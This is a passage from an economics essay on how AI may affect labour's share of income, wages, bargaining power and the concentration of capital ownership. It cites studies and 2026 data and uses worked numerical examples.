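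AI could still be responsible for the recent part of the fall, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, doubts it. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, published in September, Roytburg (2026) reports Daco's view that the productivity gains behind companies' record profit margins largely predate AI. Roytburg attributes the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, tighter control of costs and capital spending. Scheid (2026), writing for the financial-data company S&P Global, gives AI part of the credit.

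Productivity data only modestly support Scheid. Output per hour has grown by 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth was 5.2 per cent in the same quarter of 2025 but soon slowed, so one quarter is too short a period to establish a new trend.

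Prices explain more of the recent fall than productivity does. Labour's share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the unit's price. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September figures, labour cost per unit in the business sector rose by 1.4 per cent in a year, while prices rose by 4.7 per cent. Hourly pay rose by 3.5 per cent, so labour's share would have fallen by about 1 per cent even if productivity hadn't grown.

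Some of those price rises may come from oil, which Daco blames for the year's inflation. When oil prices rise, American oil producers earn more without hiring many more people. A decline in labour's share caused by oil prices could reverse if they fell, whereas a decline caused by machines taking over tasks would probably last.

### Trade, unions, market power and earlier automation

Globalisation fits the start of the decline well, because China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Companies moved labour-intensive production abroad and kept the more capital-intensive work at home. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that labour's share fell more in American industries that faced more competition from imports. They calculated that this competition could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that employees' share had lost over the previous 25 years. Globalisation fits recent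 years less well, since labour's share has continued to fall even though the United States has raised tariffs sharply.

The decline of unions began too early to explain the fall in labour's share easily. Membership had been shrinking for decades by 2001, while labour's share had held up. Union decline may have mattered more once employers could credibly threaten to move production abroad, in which case the two causes worked together.

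Market power can lower labour's share in two ways. A company with few rivals can set prices further above its costs, and companies that need few workers can take sales from those that need many. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor and colleagues, 2020) found that labour's share fell mainly because sales moved to firms where it was already low, and much less because it fell inside the typical firm.

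Profit data count against simple accumulation of capital as an explanation for the change in labour's share. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found that the return to capital in American companies outside finance has been unusually high since the pandemic, as Phillips reports. If companies had just added more of the same machines, the return should have fallen. But market power, weaker bargaining by workers and technology that favours capital could each have raised it, and Feroli's result doesn't show which of them did.

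Among the other explanations for changes in labour's share, earlier automation is the most similar to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly blamed it for slower employment growth before 2019. If AI is now extending automation into office work, the old trend and the AI effect have the same mechanism, and the only question is how much AI has added.

Other countries provide a partial test of these explanations. Gutiérrez and Piton, in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), noticed that European statistics for companies include far more housing and self-employment than American ones. They corrected for this and found that labour's share had been fairly stable in every major economy they studied except the United States. European companies buy much the same computers and robots as American ones, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the American decline.

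That evidence ends well before the AI boom, and not everyone agrees with it. Loukas Karabarbounis uses data up to 2022 to document a continuing decline in labour's share in the United States and other countries, according to the abstract quoted in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026). Both findings are consistent with a technological cause, but Gutiérrez and Piton's suggests that American laws and markets made its effects worse.

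### Krugman's crowding-out argument

AI spending could also reduce the demand for workers before AI can replace them. The economist Paul Krugman argued in October 2026 that this spending crowds out investment that would employ more people. Crowding out happens when one kind of spending raises the cost of something that others need, such as credit, electricity or electricians. If AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres, for example, interest rates may rise until a builder cancels a housing estate and lays off workers.

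The argument holds only if AI investment employs fewer Americans per dollar than the spending it displaces. That is plausible because much of the equipment is imported. Roytburg cites data showing that net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year up to 2023.

Suppose $100 billion moves from house building to AI servers, and 40 per cent of spending on houses goes to American wages but only 15 per cent of spending on servers does. American workers would lose $25 billion of pay in the first round of spending. These percentages are hypothetical, and the loss would be smaller if some of the server money would otherwise have gone to shareholders who spent little of it.

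Some of the evidence fits Krugman's argument. Hiring is weak, and high interest rates are hurting housing while AI companies sell record amounts of debt. But inflation and a national debt of $40 trillion also push interest rates up. AI companies still pay for most of their investment out of profits, and foreign lenders supply some of the rest, so a dollar spent on servers doesn't necessarily take a dollar away from American builders.

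Building data centres also employs people. A manager in the Chicago area told the Federal Reserve that without data centres, construction and manufacturing would be in recession. If those workers would otherwise have been unemployed, AI spending has added to the demand for labour. Crowding out is a bigger risk when nearly everyone already has a job and the central bank is keeping interest rates high to control prices.

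A fairly direct test for AI investment crowding out other investment would be whether house builders and small firms pay more to borrow in weeks when AI companies sell a lot of bonds. Labour's share of income is a poor test, because a cancelled housing estate removes both wages and profits. If builders spend about the same fraction of their income on wages as other firms do, thousands of jobs could disappear while labour's share hardly changed.

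### Studies of jobs and pay

In November, Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far (IANS, *US*, 2026). He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) provides the best-known evidence on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data on millions of American employees from the payroll company ADP. They compared people of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall, and pay changed little.

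Lichtinger and Hosseini found a similar pattern with a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They followed about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to put AI into use. After adoption, these firms employed fewer junior staff relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, such as having hired too many in 2021.

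In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of hours and earnings. Many of the workers used chatbots, and these users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average. The researchers compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent.

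The American and Danish results are compatible, because beginners can suffer losses even when the average for all workers does not fall, and data on a firm's employees leave out people it never hired. Denmark also has strong unions and different hiring rules. All three studies mostly cover chatbots far less capable than current AI systems, so they are better evidence about why labour's share fell up to 2025 than about what will happen next.

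Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that exposed occupations were hiring fewer young people. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells AI, but the result agrees with the payroll study.

Even if AI caused the whole drop in employment among young workers, those job losses could explain very little of the fall in labour's share. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations earned 1 per cent of all pay, losing 13 per cent of their jobs would reduce total pay by 0.13 per cent and labour's share by about 0.07 percentage points. The share fell by about 0.9 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

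Slower immigration may also be holding back employment. In Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, an expert named Beach said that removing immigrants had halved labour force growth and might help explain the low labour share. The effect on jobs is easy to see, but it is doubtful that slower immigration lowers labour's share, because scarcer labour should raise that share if capital and labour are gross complements, as most estimates suggest.

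Workers are so far receiving a smaller share of what they produce, but wage labour has not yet begun to disappear. Total hours worked in American businesses outside farming rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter, and middle-class households still depend mainly on their pay.

### How an AI effect would look different

The possible causes would hurt different workers and leave different traces in prices, output and interest rates.

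| Cause | Who would lose most | What else would happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | people in exposed occupations, at firms that use AI | output per hour rises at those firms |
| AI spending crowds out other investment | builders and others whose employers rely on credit | borrowing costs rise, and exposure to AI makes no difference |
| Market power | workers in industries that a few firms dominate | prices rise faster than costs |
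| Globalisation | workers whose products compete with imports | production moves abroad |
| Weaker unions | workers who used to have a union | pay lags even where technology stays the same |

The causes can overlap. For example, AI may help the largest firms take sales from their rivals, and economists would then attribute part of its effect to market power. National totals can't separate the two causes, so researchers need to compare similar firms before and after some of them adopt AI.

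The clearest sign of an AI effect would be experienced workers losing hours or pay at firms that use AI heavily, while workers in the same occupations at other firms did not. Finding the same pattern in Denmark, where employers and unions negotiate under very different rules, would strengthen the evidence.

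## Who would own the capital and whether ownership would concentrate

When labour's share falls, people lose income as workers and gain it as owners, so the effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. Suppose ten households earn equal wages and have a total income of 100. If each owns a tenth of the capital, each receives 10 whether capital's share is 30 or 60 per cent. If one household owns all the capital, a rise in capital's share from 30 to 60 per cent raises its income from 37 to 64 and cuts each other household's from 7 to 4.

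### How unequal ownership is now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a quarter of the population owned all the wealth in equal shares and the rest owned nothing, the coefficient would be 0.75, or 0.9 if only a tenth owned it.

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022.

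Newer data show much the same pattern. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's wealth estimates for the second quarter of 2026. The table compares them with the 2023 figures for shares that Trammell uses.

| Households, by wealth | Share of all wealth, 2026 | Share of listed shares, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
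| Next 40% | 28.8% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 1% |
| Gini coefficient if households within each group were equal | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Households within each group are not equal, so the true coefficients must be higher than those in the last row. Trammell first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report, but replaced it with 0.75 because he suspected a mistake. The Federal Reserve's figures suggest that 0.83 was closer.

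The top 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the series began in 1989, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Wealth has also become more concentrated within that group. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the top 0.1 per cent have more than doubled their wealth since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 per cent grew by 68 per cent.

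The Federal Reserve's household survey results are less alarming. The Federal Reserve described wealth inequality as "little changed" between 2022 and 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), although the median net worth of the poorest quarter fell by 56 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) also found that income inequality fell slightly. But the survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list, so it misses some of the largest gains.

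Much of the recent rise in concentration comes from rising share prices. Shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). CBS News attributes the market's gains in 2025 largely to investment in AI. A crash would therefore reduce the top 1 per cent's share of wealth, at least for a while.

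Share ownership does not seem to have become more concentrated. The top 1 per cent held about 51 per cent of shares and funds in 2026, slightly less than in the 2023 figures, though the two sources may not count exactly the same assets. But the proportion of families owning any shares, including those in funds and retirement accounts, fell from 58 per cent in 2022 to 56 per cent in 2025, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026).

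Income inequality would depend on what kind of capital people own as well as how much. If everyone held the same mix of assets, a rise in capital's share to 100 per cent would push the income Gini up to the wealth Gini. Trammell and Patel expect income to become even more unequal than that, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing. A cheap house in Kansas City is no use for running a robot factory, and even its land is worth little by itself. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

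### Why concentration might never stop

Trammell and Patel begin with a fully automated economy in which everyone saves at the same rate, earns the same return, pays the same tax rate and suffers no losses. Income inequality would then settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think inequality would in fact keep rising, for four reasons:

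1. Capital can replace labour, so accumulation no longer pushes the return down and wages up.
2. The rich save a larger part of their income than the poor.
3. The rich earn higher returns.
4. No war, confiscation, heavy tax or spendthrift heir breaks up large fortunes.

If the first and last premises hold, either of the other two is enough. The savers do not have to start out rich, since people who keep saving more than others will eventually be among the richest.

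There is reasonably good evidence that richer people save more and that larger fortunes earn higher returns. Trammell cites studies by Dynan and colleagues (2004) and by Saez and Zucman (2016), which found that richer Americans save a larger share of their income. Piketty showed that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could afford better managers and had a wider choice of investments.

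A difference in saving adds up fast. For example, two families might each start with 100 of capital, earn 10 per cent a year on it and have no wages. If one saves 80 per cent of its income and the other 40 per cent, their wealth grows by 8 and 4 per cent a year respectively.

| Year | High saver's wealth | Low saver's wealth | High saver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 25 | 685 | 267 | 72% |
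| 50 | 4,690 | 711 | 87% |
| 100 | 219,976 | 5,050 | 98% |

The ratio between the two fortunes doubles every 18 years. If the first premise failed and accumulation drove the return down to 2 per cent, doubling would take 88 years, and rising wages would help people who own nothing. If both families saved 80 per cent but one earned 10 per cent and the other 8, doubling would take 46 years. If they saved the same share and earned the same return, the ratio would never change, so any initial inequality would persist.

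The fourth premise is the most fragile, because one bad event can undo decades of saving. If the richer family lost 85 per cent of its wealth in year 50, the two families would be equally wealthy again. Zvi expects that voters would redistribute on a huge scale if they still controlled the government. He also notes that groups with great wealth and little power have often had their wealth taken.

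Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning capital, even among people who save the same amount. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or to lose 60 per cent. It gains 20 per cent on average, but someone who puts in everything each time will typically lose about 11 per cent a round, because a gain and a loss together leave only 80 per cent of the original sum. Someone who puts in a third each time will typically gain about 3 per cent a round. A third is the fraction given by the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel say that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

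### How automation raises the return to wealth

Automation could concentrate ownership long before machines do all the work. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) model households that save from their wages and investments. Each year a small proportion of households lose everything and start again, as might happen when a business fails or an heir spends the family fortune.

Because fortunes keep disappearing, other households must keep building new ones, and they will do so only if saving pays well enough. The more an economy relies on capital, the faster they must build, so the higher the return has to be. In the simplest version of the model:

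return to wealth − discount rate = p × σ × net capital share

The discount rate is the return people need before they will put off spending. Moll and colleagues set p, the chance of losing everything in a given year, at 4.5 per cent, so a fortune lasts about 22 years on average. They set σ, which measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time, at 2. With these values, each rise of 10 percentage points in capital's net share raises the return by 0.9 percentage points. In many standard models, by contrast, the return always comes back to the same level in the long run, so workers eventually receive all the gains from automation.

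Moll and colleagues modelled what would happen if automation explained the whole fall in labour's share of American income between 1980 and 2014. In a fuller version of the model, which includes risky investments, investors earn a higher return than they need for their wealth to grow as fast as the economy. Automation widens that gap from 4 to 5.2 percentage points. Incomes in the top 0.1 per cent rise by 55 per cent, while incomes in the bottom half fall by 5 to 10 per cent.

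The tail index, which measures inequality at the top, rises from 0.54 to 0.65, equal to roughly 70 per cent of the increase in the data. The richest tenth of the top 1 per cent receive about 35 per cent of that group's income at an index of 0.54 and about 45 per cent at 0.65.

The data broadly support the mechanism. Safe interest rates have fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to wealthy investors rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. These investors own businesses and often borrow, so low interest rates help them. Between 1980 and 2012, capital income accounted for 30 to 70 per cent of income growth at the very top, depending on the data source.

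The size of the effect is less certain. Trade and market power may explain part of the fall in labour's share, although Moll and colleagues say that higher profit margins would affect top fortunes in a similar way. They acknowledge that inequality rises much more slowly in their model than it did in reality. If the rich save more than others, automation could increase the supply of capital along with the demand for it, which would hold down the return on capital, as happens in Caballero's model of an investment boom.

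The losses in the bottom half also depend on automation raising productivity only slightly, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Moll and colleagues assume that a machine does an automated task 30 per cent more cheaply than a person, which raises overall productivity by only about 2.5 per cent. By their formula, if productivity rose by 20 per cent instead, wages would rise by roughly a quarter with the same increase in the cost of using capital.

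### Whether fortunes dissipate fast enough

People often reply to Piketty that families rarely keep a fortune for long. The model of Moll and colleagues includes this, and studies they cite find a lot of turnover among the richest Americans. Yet turnover gives less protection as capital's share rises. If everyone earned the same wage, the simple version of the model would give:

top 1 per cent's share of income = 0.01^(1 − net capital share)

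| Net capital share | Top 1 per cent's share of income |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 63% |

The first row is far below the actual US figure because the simple version leaves out differences in pay and investment risk, but the trend matters more. A family that loses its fortune has to start again from its wages, and if wages make up only a tenth of income, very few families get far before they lose everything again.

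Turnover among the richest people also depends on new fortunes. Many of them today founded companies, so the biggest gains don't all go to the people who already had the most invested. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which people can own and leave to their children.

### Whether private investors gain first

Trammell and Patel argue that rich investors have another advantage because AI companies do much of their growing before the public can buy their shares. They calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Higher valuations could explain part of the rise, because the calculation compares the equity of closely held firms with all non-financial corporate assets. It includes ordinary family businesses as well as technology start-ups.

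They think the main cause is that companies now depend more on ideas and software than on equipment. Outsiders find such assets hard to value, and a company that explains its technology to the public may help its rivals. Large investors can examine the company in private, so they will pay more. Trammell and Patel add that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to go public.

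Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a good test of whether ownership would concentrate. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and a 17 per cent price rise on the first day valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Those figures imply about 18 billion shares in total, so the offering covered only about 5 per cent of the company.

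Founders, employees, Amazon, Alphabet and private investment funds had bought or earned their shares in Anthropic earlier. In September 2025, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The investors included the investment firms ICONIQ, Lightspeed and Fidelity, and the state-owned funds of Qatar and Singapore. The valuation then rose more than ninefold in 14 months, although some of the increase was money from new investors.

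After the listing, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares. The price soon fell below the offer price, but by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above it, according to *Fortune*. Someone who bought at the end of the first day and held until then would have gained about 24 per cent, though the price was much more volatile than that gain suggests.

The listing therefore supports the claim that private investors get the largest gains first. But private and public investors overlap more than Trammell and Patel suggest. Anyone with an index fund that held Amazon or Alphabet already owned a little of Anthropic indirectly, and Anthropic's investors in September 2025 included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

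AI companies are still going public. Trammell and Patel's example of a company closed to small savers was Elon Musk's xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. SpaceX listed in June 2026, making Musk the first trillionaire, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). Data centres cost so much that even very rich private investors may not want to pay for them alone. As long as that is true, companies have a strong reason to sell shares to the public.

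### Inheritance when wages no longer matter

Most people today begin adult life with little capital and build it up by investing part of their wages for retirement. The equipment these savings fund makes the next generation of workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this process would stop if capital could produce goods and services without labour.

A child's place in the distribution would then depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on, and hardly at all on education or talent. A family that spent its capital could not earn it back, so parents would have good reason to put their wealth into trusts that stop their heirs from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20 per cent would still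 grow by about 14 per cent.

Wealth already rises steeply with age. Households headed by someone aged 75 or over had a median net worth of $504,000 in 2025, the highest of any age group and 37 per cent more than three years earlier, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the youngest families became poorer over the same period. Older people have always had longer to save, and they gained most from rising share prices, so the gap alone is not evidence of automation. But if young people could no longer save from wages, the gap would close only through gifts or inheritance from their parents.

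Zvi points out that people in such an advanced economy might not die of old age. Inheritance would then matter less, but only because the first owners would keep their fortunes indefinitely.

### Poor countries without catch-up growth

Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones because they have many workers with little equipment. A company that moves a factory from Germany to Vietnam hires cheaper workers and makes them much more productive. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) finds that poor countries in general began to catch up only in the 1990s. Trammell and Patel therefore overstate the record when they say the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest for about 75 years.

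In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI could reverse this progress. If machines could replace workers, cheap labour would no longer attract investment, and each country's income would depend mostly on how much capital its people already owned.

Suppose people in a rich country have 20 times the income of people in a poor one. If incomes grow by 5 per cent a year in the poor country and 2 per cent in the rich one, the ratio halves in about 24 years. If people in both countries live entirely on capital, earn the same return and save at the same rate, the ratio stays at 20. The poor country could still catch up by saving a larger share of its income, but that is much harder for people who have little to spare.

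Some countries have natural resources that an automated economy would need. For example, American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. A data centre in a poor country adds to that country's GDP, but the profits go to the data centre's owners, wherever they live.

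### Pensions, cheaper goods and living standards

One reply to these worries is that pensions and index funds have already spread ownership widely. In April 2026, 58 per cent of American adults told the polling firm Gallup that they owned shares, and the Federal Reserve found that 61 per cent had a retirement account, according to an article republished by KBEW 98 Country. Some well-known statistics leave these accounts out. For example, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American* (Liverance, 2026) notes that the top tenth of Americans own 88 per cent of the shares held outside retirement accounts.

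Retirement accounts matter for households just above the middle but make little difference to the poorest half, whose 2.3 per cent share of wealth already includes them. Pension savers receive the income from their shares, but fund managers usually cast the votes, so broad ownership through funds can still leave a few people in charge of how companies use their capital.

Another reply is that competition would pass most of the gains on to consumers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created. Trammell and Patel accept that railways enriched the people who shipped goods more than those who built the lines.

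Competition among AI companies could reduce their profits, but it can't push the return on capital below what investors need to keep building. In a fully automated economy, that return would make up most of total income. Lower prices help only people who have money to spend.

Zvi's more basic objection is that absolute living standards may matter more than relative ones. In the example of the two families, the low saver ends up with only 2 per cent of the wealth but is 50 times richer than at the start. Zvi says he would gladly live in a world where he had a thousand times his present wealth and never aged, even if other people owned galaxies. Patel disagrees and considers such inequality hard to justify in itself.

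This objection is convincing for people who own some capital. It does not help the quarter of Americans who have no net wealth, because a 50-fold increase would still leave them with none. If their work lost its value too, they would depend on transfers, which a rich society could easily afford. If total income grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, a tenth of that income would give everyone today's average income. Zvi is more concerned that owners could turn their wealth into political power and might then refuse to pay even that.

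## Workers' bargaining power in firms and in politics

People who own little capital can still get a share of what an economy produces by bargaining with employers and by voting for governments that tax and regulate owners. Cheap AI could make both less effective, and it could lower wages before it replaces any workers.

### A simple bargaining formula

Workers have bargaining power if refusing to work would cost their employer something. This differs from productivity, which is how much a worker adds to output. In a simple model, the employer and the worker split what they gain by agreeing:

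wage = worker's outside option + worker's fraction × surplus

surplus = output − worker's outside option − employer's outside option

An outside option is what a worker or an employer would get if they failed to agree. Suppose a worker produces 100, could get 40 elsewhere and receives half the surplus, which is output minus both outside options. If nobody else can do the job, the employer's outside option is 0, so the surplus is 60 and the wage is 70 (40 plus half of 60).

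If AI could do the job for 80, the employer could make 20 without the worker, so the surplus from employing the worker would shrink to 40 and the wage would fall to 60. If AI could do it for 50, the wage would fall to 45, even though no job had been automated.

| Cost of using AI for the job | AI can't do it | 80 | 50 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 70 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Employer's profit | 30 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
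| Employer's loss if the worker refuses | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

The worker is equally productive in every column, but the employer loses less money in each successive column if the worker refuses to work. Once AI costs less than 40, the employer automates the job because the worker would not accept a wage that low.

Until then, lower pay keeps the worker from being replaced, since an employer who pays 45 has no reason to spend 50 on AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes this effect in a model of competing firms, in which workers who keep their jobs can end up earning little more than the AI would cost. Wages could fall further than the table shows if other employers used AI too. The worker might then get only 30 elsewhere, and the wage would be 40 if AI cost 50.

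Labour's share of output can fall for reasons other than a loss of bargaining power, although Phillips treats it as an indicator of that power. If a new tool doubled the worker's output from 100 to 200 and AI still could not do the job, the wage would rise from 70 to 120, but the worker's share would fall from 70 to 60 per cent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the American economy would likewise lower labour's share and raise average wages.

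AI can also weaken the bargaining power of a worker it makes more productive. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told Quartz (2026) that a junior lawyer who could once demand 20 per cent of billable hours now bills more but gets 10 per cent, because the firm could use AI instead. The lawyer's pay therefore falls unless billings have at least doubled.

Some economists therefore measure bargaining power directly. In *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, Cauvel and Pacitti (2021) measure it by the cost of job loss, roughly the income a worker can expect to lose if dismissed. They argue that trade, market concentration and technology reduced labour's share of income mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power.

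### How the threat of automation holds down wages

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model the threat of automation across the whole labour market. An employer with an unfilled job learns the cost of automating it and does so if the cost is low enough. Otherwise the employer advertises for a worker. If no one takes the job, the employer keeps the vacancy and may automate it later, which gives the employer an outside option in wage talks. Automation is most profitable in a boom, so the threat is strongest when workers are scarce and could otherwise win large pay rises.

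In a draft of *Robots or Workers?* (2020), Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data for 1985 to 2018. In the data, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages did. The model reproduced that figure, while a version without automation produced only about 9 times. This supports the model less than it seems to, because Leduc and Liu chose its parameters to fit the same data. In the model, the option to automate also helps workers in one way, because it makes a vacancy more valuable and employers therefore create more of them.

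*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) compares American occupations that were easier to automate with those that were harder. It finds that the threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology, and lowered them more where unions were stronger.

Under the formula, a union's negotiating skill adds little to wages when there is hardly any surplus to divide. When AI can't do the job, a union that wins three-quarters of the surplus gets a wage of 85, which is 15 more than a worker who wins half. When AI can do the job for 50, the union gets 47.5, only 2.5 more than the other worker.

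### Pay and job moves since ChatGPT

The best recent evidence is from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), which compared occupations in American knowledge industries, such as finance and professional services, by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that language models could do or speed up. By 2025, median hourly wages in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to those at the 10th percentile. The paper found no detectable change in employment.

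By the first half of 2026, starting pay for new positions had fallen by 10.8 per cent on the same comparison. The losses were largest in junior positions, where they affected people over 40 as well as the young, so AI has probably hurt more workers than studies of employment suggest.

Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to move directly from one job to another. The rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, or nearly 29 per cent of its earlier level, while long spells out of work became no more common. Pay had less influence on whether people left. In the most exposed fifth of the sample, a 1 per cent higher wage reduced departures by about 5.2 per cent before ChatGPT appeared and by 2.9 per cent afterwards.

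An employer can pay staff less when they are unlikely to leave. Under a standard wage-setting formula, those figures imply that a worker paid 100 used to add about 110 to the firm's revenue and now adds about 117. Azar and colleagues treat this as an illustration, because the formula leaves out bargaining and other influences on pay.

The bargaining formula predicts falling wages without falling employment. But the same pattern could arise if firms wanted less of the exposed work or became more selective about applicants, or if workers struggled to move into other occupations. Azar and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. They measure what AI could do, not what firms use it for, and they estimate relative wages, so average wages might still have risen. The gap in median wages also narrowed in 2025, from 6.7 per cent in 2024.

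In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) found a similar loss of mobility in different data. Since language models arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen most for workers who are highly exposed to AI and work in industries that use it heavily. These workers' risk of losing a job has changed in much the same way as other workers'. But hiring of these workers has recently shown signs of recovery.

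Economists at the investment firm Apollo found that real wages in occupations highly exposed to AI grew 6.7 percentage points less than in others after 2023, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns' *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (2025) found that more exposed occupations have slightly higher pay. Both findings can be true because well-paid professionals were more exposed to begin with, so their pay can be higher than other workers' while growing more slowly.

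### When AI gives workers more leverage

AI strengthens workers when it raises the value of something that they can do and AI cannot. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with two kinds of worker. In the model, firms need one kind to build and use AI, and those workers' wages rise throughout. AI can fully replace the other kind, so their wage is tied to the price of AI.

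In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the same abilities as AI is worth the cost of one machine, much as the compute ceiling limits wages in Restrepo's model. A worker who is worse than AI at one thing but better at another, such as coordinating a team, can earn more. In that case, better AI raises the value of human coordinators, because each of them coordinates a more productive group of machines.

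Software engineers had leverage over their employers for years. Drago and Laine (2025) write in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, that technology companies competed for them with high salaries, free meals and even laundry, but that AI's progress in programming has already changed this. A much smaller group now has that leverage. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

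AI's effect on workers' bargaining power depends heavily on which part of a job it takes over. Ahn and Carollo cite research by Autor and Thompson (2025), who found that automating the simple parts of an occupation tends to raise its pay but reduce employment. The remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it. Automating the expert parts tends to lower pay and increase employment. Automating simple tasks may therefore give the workers who stay in an occupation more bargaining power while reducing their number.

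AI could also strengthen employees' bargaining power by making it cheaper to work for themselves. If a designer no longer needed to hire a bookkeeper or a marketer, their potential self-employment income might rise from 40 to 60. In the original example, their wage would then rise from 70 to 80, even if they never left the firm.

The evidence on self-employment is mixed. According to Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for start-ups, the share of new American start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24 per cent in 2019 to 36 per cent in early 2025, though its figures don't measure how many of these founders relied on AI. Self-employment offers workers little protection from AI when their customers can buy the same AI. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI on a large online platform lost about 2 per cent of their jobs and 5 per cent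 of their earnings after ChatGPT's release.

### What unions have won

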